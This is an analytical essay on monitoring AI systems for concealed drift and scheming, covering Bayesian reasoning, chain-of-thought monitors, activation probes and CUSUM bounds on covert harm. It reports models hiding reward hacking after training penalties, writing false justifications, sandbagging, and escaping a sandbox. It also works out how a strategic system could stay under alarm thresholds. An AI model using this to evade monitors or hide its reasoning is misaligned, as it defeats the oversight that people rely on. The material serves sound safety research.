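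The quantity an operator measures may not track the important one even when drift is accidental, but accidental drift has no tendency to avoid what is measured. A strategic system could keep its flagged share at 2 percent and depart in some respect that nobody measures. Sethi and Kantardzic found a weakness of this kind in a detector they had designed, which counted the cases a classifier was unsure about and had worked well on ordinary drift in several fields. An opponent who submitted only cases the classifier was sure about would leave the count unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that common methods of comparing two windows of data miss certain changes however much data they receive, and that combining detectors narrows the gap.

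Finally, an ordinary monitor relies on the assistant behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If a fault is accidental, a random sample of the assistant's sessions gives a fair picture of the rest. A strategic system could behave well in any session it believed was being checked, and the results would then describe only those sessions.

The obvious remedy is a honeypot, a test that looks like real work and offers a tempting chance to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues explain that passing such tests would not prove a system harmless, even if it could not recognise them, because it might judge that the opportunity was not worth the risk of getting caught, or misbehave so rarely that no test of practical length would record a departure. How well current systems can recognise tests is a separate, empirical question.

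### What a quiet monitor proves

Operators naturally take a long silence as reassurance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much reassurance they are entitled to. Let p be the probability of drift before the monitor runs, d the probability that the monitor would catch the drift, and f the probability of a false alarm over the same period. If the monitor stays quiet, the probability of drift becomes:

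P(drift | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10 percent and f is 5 percent. The probability that the system has not drifted and the monitor stays silent is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the monitor catches 95 percent of accidental drift, the probability that such drift has occurred and gone undetected is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so silence lowers the chance of accidental drift to 0.005/0.860, or about 0.6 percent. If the monitor catches 7 percent of concealed drift, the probability of undetected drift is 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.093, and silence lowers the chance of concealed drift only to 0.093/0.948, or about 9.8 percent. The table also shows what an alarm would indicate, treating each kind of drift separately.

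| Kind of drift | Caught | Before | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Concealed | 7% | 10% | 9.8% | 13% |

Silence is evidence against drift only to the extent that drift would make silence less likely. This monitor stays quiet 95 percent of the time on a healthy system and 93 percent of the time on one with concealed drift, so the operator learns almost nothing from its silence. If the monitor caught concealed drift exactly as often as it raised false alarms, silence would leave the 10 percent probability of concealed drift unchanged.

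Waiting longer has limited value. Even if each period were an independent test, it would take about 138 periods without an alarm to reduce the probability of concealed drift to 0.6 percent. A healthy system would hardly ever go that long without an alarm, because false alarms would occur every 20 periods on average. The periods are also unlikely to be independent, since whatever hid the drift in one period will probably hide it in the next.

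An operator usually has to worry about both kinds of drift. Suppose the 10 percent chance of drift consists of 9 percent for accidental drift and 1 percent for concealed drift. After one quiet period, the chance of accidental drift falls to about 0.5 percent. The chance of concealed drift rises slightly, to 1.1 percent, because accidental drift is now less likely and the remaining possibilities are each a little more likely. The total has dropped from 10 percent to 1.6 percent, but concealed drift, which began as a tenth of the risk, now makes up about two-thirds of it.

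The result depends heavily on the 7 percent figure, which represents a very capable opponent. If the concealment were clumsy and the monitor caught half of these cases, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. Much of the disagreement about drift monitors is therefore about how well a system could hide its drift.

### Could any evidence count against scheming?

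Critics may object that this reasoning makes scheming unfalsifiable. If a developer should still suspect a system when the monitor raises no alerts and the tests find no problems, it is hard to see how the developer could ever rule out scheming.

The calculation, however, covers only one kind of evidence, the silence of a monitor that the system may know how to avoid. An alarm from the same monitor is also weak evidence, since it raises the probability of concealed drift only to 13 percent. Other observations can change the probability much more, provided that they would probably come out differently if the system were scheming. Suppose an investigator searched the favoured supplier's files, and the search would find leaked documents 80 percent of the time if there were any and never otherwise. Finding nothing would lower the probability of concealed leaking from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent.

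The safety-case sketch lists further evidence of this kind. A developer could show that a system fails at the reasoning that scheming requires, or that a strong red team cannot get harmful actions past the controls. Researchers might also learn which features of training tend to produce scheming and check that a given model's training had none of them.

A narrower form of the objection is that a scheming system might fail an ability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues discuss checking for this by training the model on examples of excellent performance and then giving it new tasks of exactly the same type. A model that learned from the examples should find it very hard to keep failing on purpose. The check assumes, among other things, that the model cannot resist the training and that the examples come from a performer at least as capable as the model.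 Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that developers had not yet confidently met many of the conditions on which the paper's arguments depend. On this account, it is possible to test for scheming, but the tests that matter are harder to run than a drift monitor.

Another objection is that the worst case is too severe a standard, since a sufficiently powerful imaginary opponent defeats every monitor. Researchers who favour adversarial analysis largely accept this. Dalvi and colleagues call it highly unrealistic to assume that an opponent in their setting plays perfectly. Kloft and Laskov doubt that any analysis could be useful for every attack in all circumstances, so they specify what share of the data the opponent controls. In their hypothetical example, Balesni and colleagues do not give the red team full control over the model's internal workings, because no set of controls could then pass.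 A claim that a monitor works against an opponent therefore means little unless its designers state what that opponent knows and can change.

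## The case for watching reasoning and internal activity

An office assistant that set out to leak documents could keep its share of flagged messages near 2 percent by choosing which emails to send. It might have much less control over the text it writes while working out what to send, or over the calculations inside the model. Some researchers who accept that a strategic system could evade an ordinary drift monitor therefore favour monitoring visible reasoning and internal activity instead. Visible reasoning, or "chain of thought", is the text a model writes while it works on a task, and internal activity is the numbers it computes along the way.

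*Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) makes the fullest case for monitoring visible reasoning. Its 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues call reasoning monitors imperfect and recommend using them alongside other safety methods. Balesni also led the work on safety cases for scheming. The two approaches overlap in that testing a reasoning monitor might, according to the paper, require a red team that tries to evade it.

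Large developers already monitor both reasoning and internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's first layer of monitoring as probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can review a whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google also uses both signals and counts reasoning monitors among its most effective techniques.

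### How a reasoning monitor works

A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model with written instructions about what to look for. It receives the agent's reasoning, often with a record of its actions, and flags anything suspicious. The surrounding software can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. An operator can also track drift by feeding the weekly share of flagged sessions into a CUSUM in place of the share of flagged emails.

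OpenAI researchers monitored an advanced reasoning model's reasoning during its training. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The agent often stated its plan to cheat plainly. Korbak and colleagues attribute this openness partly to how such models are trained. Training usually rewards the final answer and not the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain intentions that would be penalised if they appeared in the answer.

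Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write out what it is doing. The first is that it may tend to, because it learned from human text and from training that encouraged long reasoning, though they do not expect that tendency to hold under pressure. The second is that it may have to on hard tasks, because of how nearly all current language models work.

Such a model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. Results cannot move back down, so the number of layers limits how many steps in one pass can depend on one another. But each token the model writes then enters at the bottom of the stack, where the model can build on it, so the written text serves as working memory. If one pass allowed three dependent steps, a calculation with 12 such steps would take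 at least four passes, and the model would have to write down something about its progress after each of the first three.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, these models must use their reasoning text as working memory, and that people can by default understand it. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on habits models pick up from human language, and could fail if a model came to give words private meanings. Even if both claims hold, the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

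The amount of reasoning that concealed drift requires is also uncertain. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks require extensive reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But the office assistant would only have to keep a rough count of flagged messages and stay below a limit. A capable model could probably do that without writing anything down, so the argument from necessity is weaker for simple concealment than for complex plans.

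### How a probe works

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect passages from two known groups, such as passages the model wrote honestly and passages it wrote when instructed to deceive. They record the activations for each passage and fit a formula that separates the two groups.

Suppose there were only two activations, *a* and *b*. They average 1 and 2 in the honest passages, and 3 and 1 in the deceptive passages. A simple probe uses the differences between these averages as its weights, 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 2 = −1. Its score is therefore 2*a* − *b*. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5, so the researchers might set the threshold halfway, at 2.5.

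| Passage | *a* | *b* | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Deceptive average | 3 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| New passage A | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | No |
| New passage B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

A real probe works on thousands of activations. Engineers usually choose its weights by a standard statistical fit and its threshold by the false-alarm rate they can accept. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds only a weighted sum, which takes little enough computation to run on everything the model writes. The score measures how closely new activations resemble those of the deceptive examples, but it doesn't directly measure what the model intends.

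Relying on a probe therefore means assuming that deception in real use produces activations like those in the training examples. That is hard to check for scheming. Researchers can easily collect passages in which a model deceives on instruction, but a model hiding a goal of its own might produce different activations. Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute is fairly optimistic about present systems. Taylor's personal view is that researchers can usually find a hidden goal they have built into a model if the model is aware of it, for example by examining the model's internal activity. Problems the model is unaware of are usually much harder to find. A scheming model would presumably be aware of its goal, which is a point in favour of probes.

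The two signals can also fail because of different changes in the model. A reasoning monitor stops being useful if the model no longer needs to write down its steps, or writes them in a way that misleads the monitor. A probe can fail if the model starts to represent deception with a different pattern of activations, even if its written reasoning remains candid.

### Google's training accident

When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The reward hacks were shortcuts like the cheating in Vaid's experiments. No part of the run went into a released model.

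According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, as measured by how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

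Suppose the 26 percent rise applied to the shortcuts themselves. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 1,260 at the end, and the number taken silently would have risen from 112 to about 459. An operator who tracked only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while silent shortcuts quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it had removed the reasoning from view so that the penalty could not act on it. In that run, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This comparison is the main evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Without it, the silence could be explained by the model becoming terser as it improved.

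The model could produce this result without intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training involved, makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that takes a shortcut loses points if it writes about it, but may keep them if it doesn't. Training can therefore favour shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, and the written reasoning then stops reflecting the behaviour.

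The case falls between accidental drift and concealed strategic drift. The text looked clean because of a penalty on the monitored text during training, not because the model planned to hide anything. An operator who lets a monitor's signal feed back into training can end up with a monitor that stays quiet while the problem remains.

OpenAI had seen the same pattern in a deliberate experiment. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for its reasoning in 2025, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Anthropic also trained against its models' chain of thought by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that this affected about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview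 and was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood is less worried about the damage to that model than about developers whose training does not go according to plan.

Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors to keep them useful, but training may still put indirect pressure on the reasoning they read. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good could also change the reasoning. And if developers use a reasoning monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, many rounds of this may select for models whose reasoning the monitor is least likely to flag.

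### Is the reasoning faithful?

Critics object that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints. Anthropic now treats reasoning transcripts with caution when it investigates model behaviour.

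One reply is that these tests classify too many explanations as unfaithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even when those steps don't explicitly mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Supporters also point out that using a hint takes almost no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions and do not separate what a model tends to write from what it has to write. A model that can follow a hint silently might still have to write down the steps of a long plan. Researchers call a model's written reasoning monitorable if it shows enough for a monitor to catch the system doing something undesirable, even if the record is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes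 to measure whether a reader can follow the text (its legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (its coverage).

Developers might also train models to be more open. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it, then used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers based on hints. Afterwards, 6 percent of its responses were unacknowledged reward hacks, compared with 88 percent for a model that skipped the first stage. The model acknowledged a hint's influence in 8 percent of cases before training, 42 percent after the first stage and 94 percent after the reinforcement learning. Training can therefore push reasoning towards openness as well as away from it. However, the researchers knew in advance what kind of shortcut the model should acknowledge, and a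 developer worried about an unknown hidden goal would not know what to train the model to disclose.

Seeing an agent's reasoning can sometimes make a monitor worse, which weakens the case for watching it. In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the related model GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or the cause. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse for each action, and the institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found settings where reasoning helped a monitor catch problems it would otherwise have missed, so an operator would have to test its own combination of agent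 and monitor.

### Models that need fewer written steps

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would take. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes without written steps, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

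OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Some changes in architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, although it calls its measures imperfect. With "latent reasoning", a more drastic change, a model would feed its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing text, and might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

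Supporters reply that a developer can measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and rely on the monitor only for harms that need more reasoning than that. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires such measurements for any safety case that rests on reasoning. It also suggests that developers might train another model to translate reasoning that is no longer readable. The reply is sound, but the protection can end if models become able to do more without written reasoning. If a certain kind of sabotage took about as much thought as a 20-minute problem, a model that could silently solve only 6-minute problems would have to write out its plan, but one that could silently solve 40-minute problems would not.

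A model could also write out its reasoning but omit the incriminating parts. That takes a different ability, control over the text. The 13 models covered in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* were poor at this, but models have improved since.

### Probes and shifting representations

Probes avoid the problem of silent reasoning because they use the model's activations instead of its text, but further training can change those activations. In the two-number example, suppose an update to the model left the honest average at 1 and 2 but moved the deceptive average to 1 and 4. The old probe would give the deceptive average a score of 2 − 4 = −2, lower than the honest one. If the operator were tracking the average score over time, more deception would lower it and look like an improvement.

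Researchers could repair the probe by refitting it on new examples. The differences between the averages would now be 0 and 2, and the new score, 2*b*, would be 4 for honest passages and 8 for deceptive ones. They would have to refit the probe after every update that might have moved the activations, and until they did, a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that the model was honest. Researchers don't yet know how often training moves activations this far. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether new probes become harder to train as a result.

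Supporters of these signals mostly answer by combining them, since a change that defeats a probe may leave the reasoning readable, or vice versa. OpenAI tested its layered system on records of an incident in which its agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in in the records. The test shows that the evidence was detectable. But OpenAI designed the safeguards after the incident, and agents in a recording cannot respond to a new monitor.

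A case from September 2026 is more convincing because it happened live. A model in training used a network fault to reach the open internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But we can't calculate a detection rate from one success, because nobody knows how many cases the system missed.

### How mature each method is

The broadest assessment of these methods comes from Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as a review of the literature. Taylor's summary rates the methods roughly as follows:

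| Method | State in May 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reading visible reasoning | The most informative signal | Training pressure and new architectures |
| Watching actions alone | A minimum level of oversight | Works best where harmful actions are obvious |
| Tests before release | In use | Models recognise tests and adjust |
| Probes | Starting to enter production | Internal concepts may change |
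| More advanced study of internal activity | Experimental, mainly in audits | Not ready for broad safety-critical use |
| Training models to be honest | Mostly at an early stage | May not carry over to real use |

The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. It concludes overall that current methods work fairly well on current systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, and that newer methods are not mature enough to compensate. By December 2026 the institute had tracked some of these properties in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

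UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes several disagreements among experts that affect how far a developer should rely on reasoning and internal activity. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, developers will lose one of their strongest signals. They also disagreed about how far models will come to use concepts that people do not share, which would make both probes and reasoning harder to interpret.

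Another dispute is whether a model trained to be honest, or to reason more openly, would stay that way outside training. A scheming model might learn to behave as its trainers want only while they are grading it. There was a similar disagreement about honeypots, and therefore about how much weight a developer should give a good honeypot result when deciding whether to release a model.

Finally, the experts disagreed about whether it would be enough to watch a system's actions and block or reverse the suspicious ones. If so, developers could do without seeing a model's reasoning. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm a system could do through actions that never look suspicious enough to stop.

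## How much harm fits below an alarm threshold

Mathematicians have worked out how much harm a system could do before a CUSUM raised an alarm, provided that the harm shows in the readings. The monitor would catch the office assistant within weeks if it leaked heavily, but a lighter leak could go on much longer while passing on less each week. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, looked for the rate that does the most total harm. The adversary in their model knows the false-alarm budget γ and chooses the size of its departure accordingly. The 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues extends the analysis from continuous measurement to readings taken one at a time.

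### Why the delay can grow with γ

The change moves the average reading from zero to a constant μ, measured in standard deviations. Ramtin and colleagues define harm, which they call damage, as μ times the average detection delay. One unit of harm is therefore a departure of one standard deviation for one reading.

The monitor is a CUSUM tuned to μ, with a threshold of h units of evidence. Under continuous measurement, two exact formulas describe it:

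average time to a false alarm = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

average detection delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

The first formula describes a system that has not changed, but it contains μ because the monitor is tuned to μ. The operator sets the first average equal to γ, solves for h, and substitutes it into the second formula.

If μ is fixed and γ is large, e^h dominates the first formula. The threshold h is then roughly log(γμ²/2) and the delay roughly 2h/μ², so the delay grows only with log γ, as Lorden found. But suppose the opponent chooses μ = c/√γ, where c is a constant. Setting the first average equal to γ now gives e^h − h − 1 = c²/2. Because γ has dropped out of the equation, h stays the same however rare the operator makes false alarms. Dividing the second formula by the first gives:

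delay / γ = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / (e^h − h − 1)

The right-hand side depends only on h, so the delay is a fixed fraction of γ. With c = 1, the fraction is about 56 percent. As c shrinks, the fraction approaches 100 percent, and the monitor takes nearly as long to detect a drifting system as to raise a false alarm on a healthy one. Ramtin and colleagues call an opponent covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ.

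Lorden's approximation greatly overestimates the detection delay here. For an average wait of γ = 10,000 readings before a false alarm and a shift of μ = 0.01, log γ divided by μ²/2 gives a delay of about 184,000 readings, or 18 times γ. The exact formula gives about 5,640.

A rough calculation explains the square root. Over n readings, chance moves the sum by about √n, while a steady departure of μ per reading adds nμ. The departure becomes distinguishable from chance only once nμ exceeds √n, which takes about 1/μ² readings. If μ is 1/√γ, this takes about γ readings, by which point the departure has added up to about √γ.

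The same pattern appears in covert communication, where a sender tries to hide that it is transmitting at all. According to the "square root law" set out in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), a sender who uses a noisy channel n times can hide on the order of √n bits.

For separate rather than continuous readings, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the same two formulas become exact as the change shrinks, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of μ²/2. Earlier authors had used them only as approximations. The proof covers normally distributed readings whose average or spread changes, and exponentially distributed readings.

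### The figures for γ = 10,000

If the monitor takes a reading every hour, γ = 10,000 allows one false alarm in about 14 months. The formulas then give these results, with a last column for a system that departs by the same amount for 10,000 readings with no monitor:

| Departure (μ) | Threshold (h) | Average delay | Harm before the alarm | Harm with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 15 | 15 | 10,000 |
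| 0.1 | 4.0 | 605 | 61 | 1,000 |
| 0.033 | 2.2 | 2,330 | 77 | 330 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,370 | 9 | 10 |

The most harmful steady departure is about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. It does five times as much harm as a departure of a full standard deviation because it goes undetected for about 155 times as long. For smaller departures, the detection delay keeps growing but can't go much beyond γ, so the total harm falls.

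Under these formulas, the maximum is always about 0.77 × √γ. Quadrupling γ to 40,000 doubles the maximum to 154 but raises the delay for μ = 1 only from 15 to 18 readings. An operator who tested the monitor only on large changes would think that raising γ had almost no downside.

The office assistant's operator takes weekly readings and has a γ of about 100. The maximum harm is then 7.7 units, caused by a departure of about a third of a standard deviation that lasts an average of 23 weeks before the alarm. If the assistant sends 800 messages a week, one standard deviation (half a percentage point) is four messages, so the maximum is about 31 extra flagged messages. With no monitor, an assistant that exceeded its baseline by four flagged messages a week would produce 400 extra in 100 weeks.

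These weekly figures are approximate because the formulas assume continuous measurement. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) calculated how CUSUM performs on separate readings for shifts from 0.01 to 1 and found that a corrected version of the continuous formulas was fairly accurate for small shifts.

The operator can reduce the maximum by accepting more false alarms, but halving it means accepting four times as many. Reducing the noise in the readings works better. If a more consistent checker halved the standard deviation to two messages a week, the same 7.7 units would be about 15 messages instead of 31, with no increase in false alarms.

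All the noise that reaches the monitor helps conceal drift, including errors in the operator's estimate of normal behaviour. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and Bash, 2026) shows the same effect for a watcher who subtracts a known public signal before looking for a hidden one. How much a sender can hide depends on the receiver's own noise plus whatever part of the public signal the watcher fails to subtract.

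### Poor detection, limited harm

The monitor is poor at detecting a covert opponent. At μ = 0.01, it takes more than half as long to catch a drifting system as to raise a false alarm on a healthy one, so the operator learns little from either an alarm or its absence. Ramtin and colleagues write that such an opponent makes the procedure ineffective.

The same monitor limits harm well. A system that knew γ and chose the best steady departure would do about 77 units of harm before the alarm, whereas an unwatched system could do 10,000 units over 10,000 readings at μ = 1. This advantage increases with γ, because the harm before the alarm grows with √γ while an unwatched system's harm grows with γ.

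Security engineers who protect factories and power plants have adopted the second standard. In *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016) propose measuring how much damage an undetected attack can do for a given limit on false alarms. They report that the right combination and configuration of detectors can reduce that damage in several cases.

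Ranking opponents by detection delay instead of total harm changes which one looks most dangerous. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes earlier work on covert adversaries as equating maximum damage with a delay on the order of the time to a false alarm. By that definition, a system with μ = 0.001 would be among the most successful in the table, although it does only 9 units of harm. The low total is reassuring to an operator who wants to limit leaks, but the long delay matters more if the operator wants to know whether the assistant is scheming at all.

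The limit of 77 units of harm applies only up to the first alarm. If the operator investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor, the system can do another 77 units of harm before the next alarm. If investigators miss the cause half the time, the average total doubles to 154. The 77-unit limit is also an average over many possible runs, and in some of them chance would keep the monitor's running total low for much longer.

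### When the operator does not know μ

The calculation so far favours the operator by assuming the monitor is tuned to the exact departure the opponent chose. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016) examines monitors tuned to the wrong departure. The guaranteed minimum time to a false alarm still holds, because it depends only on how the system behaves before any change, but detection takes longer. For a shift in the average, the running total trends upward only if the true shift is more than half the assumed one.

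With γ = 10,000 and a monitor tuned to μ = 1, an opponent who keeps the departure at about 0.08 goes undetected for about 3,600 readings on average and does about 290 units of harm, nearly four times the earlier maximum.

Published figures for a standard chart follow the same pattern. JMP lists average delays for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, which gives a false alarm about every 465 readings. A shift of one standard deviation takes 10.4 readings to detect, a shift of a half takes 38, and a shift of a quarter takes 139. Multiplying each shift by its delay gives 10, 19 and 35 units of harm. The square-root formula gives a maximum of about 17 for a correctly tuned monitor with that budget. (The chart looks for shifts in both directions, which explains part of the gap.)

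The operator can avoid most of this loss by tuning the monitor to the departure that would do the most harm. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) proves a related result: for certain families of possible changes, a rule designed for the "least favorable" change has the shortest worst-case delay over the whole family. The same idea works for harm here. If the operator tunes the monitor to a departure of 0.033, no steady departure does more than about 77 units of harm.

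A monitor tuned to small shifts is slower to detect obvious changes. Tuned to 0.033, it takes about 66 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, instead of 15. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) gives comparable figures for a close relative of CUSUM. When the procedure was tuned to a shift of 0.5 and the true shift was 0.1, the delay was 286 readings, against 194 with correct tuning. When it was tuned to 0.1 and the true shift was 0.5, the delay was 40 readings, against 27. An operator worried about both accidents and concealment might therefore run two monitors and divide the false-alarm budget between them.

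Other methods estimate the size of the change from the data. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes detectors that use the best-fitting size, average over many possible sizes, or keep updating an estimate. According to *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the best-fit method doesn't require a minimum size.

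However, no method can push the opponent's maximum below about 77. A correctly tuned CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay against a known change, so any other monitor with the same γ would need at least 2,330 readings in the worst case to detect a departure of 0.033. As long as the opponent sticks to steady departures, neither side can then improve its result by changing strategy alone. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, also treat detection as a zero-sum game. They find that a generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against attackers who make the best trade-off between impact and detectability.

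### Departures that vary

A strategic system can vary the amount by which it departs at each reading. This might do more harm than a constant departure if the operator has tuned the monitor for steady drift, but Ramtin and colleagues' theorems do not quantify any extra harm.

A simple argument still gives a limit. Suppose the operator uses a CUSUM with no allowance, which keeps a running total of the raw readings and never lets it fall below zero. If its alarm threshold is h, it raises a false alarm after h² readings on average under continuous measurement. To average γ = 10,000 readings between false alarms, the operator sets h at 100.

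When the alarm sounds, the running total is exactly 100, including everything the departures have added. Chance adds nothing on average, and the rule that the total can't fall below zero can only raise it. So the departures add at most 100 units on average by the time the alarm sounds, whatever their timing. This limit holds even for a system that can see the running total and adjust to it, as long as it can't lower the readings in some other way.

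The square root of γ therefore applies beyond steady drift. Other researchers have sought the fastest detection rule for changes that vary over time, for example in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023), and nuclear inspectors have tests designed for every possible pattern of loss.

### Small departures and single acts

Harm might not be proportional to the departure. If the first few leaked documents reveal most of a secret, halving the rate of leaking would not halve the harm. Ramtin and colleagues allow for this by setting the harm per reading to the Kullback–Leibler divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The maximum total harm then grows in proportion to γ^(1−ρ). For a shift of μ in the average, the divergence is μ²/2, so harm proportional to μ corresponds to ρ = 1/2 and gives the familiar √γ.

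If harm grew with the square root of μ, ρ would be 1/4 and the maximum would grow with γ^(3/4). With γ = 10,000, a departure of 0.01 would do about 564 units of harm, ten times as much as under the proportional rule, while a departure of 1 would still do 15. As ρ approaches 0, the maximum becomes nearly proportional to γ and the monitor provides hardly any protection.

If small departures do disproportionately little harm, the monitor provides much more protection. With harm equal to μ² per reading, a departure of 0.01 does about half a unit of harm before the alarm. This may be realistic for some kinds of drift. For example, an assistant that becomes slightly ruder may do almost no damage, even though a very rude one loses customers.

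The limit does not apply to a single catastrophic act. The argument about varying departures assumed that the total rises smoothly to 100, but with separate readings, one act can take it from 0 to 10,000 in a single step. The alarm would sound at once, but only after the harm had happened. Smuggling out the weights of a dangerous model, Balesni and colleagues' example, is such an act.

The act might also barely change the monitor's reading. If the office assistant sends one disastrous email and the checker flags it, one extra flag among 800 messages raises that week's reading by a quarter of a standard deviation. The chance of an alarm that week rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent if the operator tests each week separately with γ = 100.

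Average delay is the wrong measure for short attacks, which may end before the average delay has passed. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) instead measures how likely a rule that judges each reading separately is to miss the attack within a set number of readings. With γ = 10,000, such a rule would raise an alarm when a reading was about 3.7 standard deviations above average. It would catch a one-reading departure of two standard deviations about 4 percent of the time, and one of five standard deviations about 90 percent of the time. To prevent the harm, the operator would also need a check that could stop the act before it took effect.

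### Harm outside the signal

The square-root limit applies only to what the monitor measures. In the office example, the maximum was about 31 extra flagged messages. That would mean about 31 leaks if the checker flagged every leak, or about 310 if it flagged one in ten. If the assistant leaked documents only in messages that the checker never flagged, μ would be zero, and an alarm would occur only by chance.

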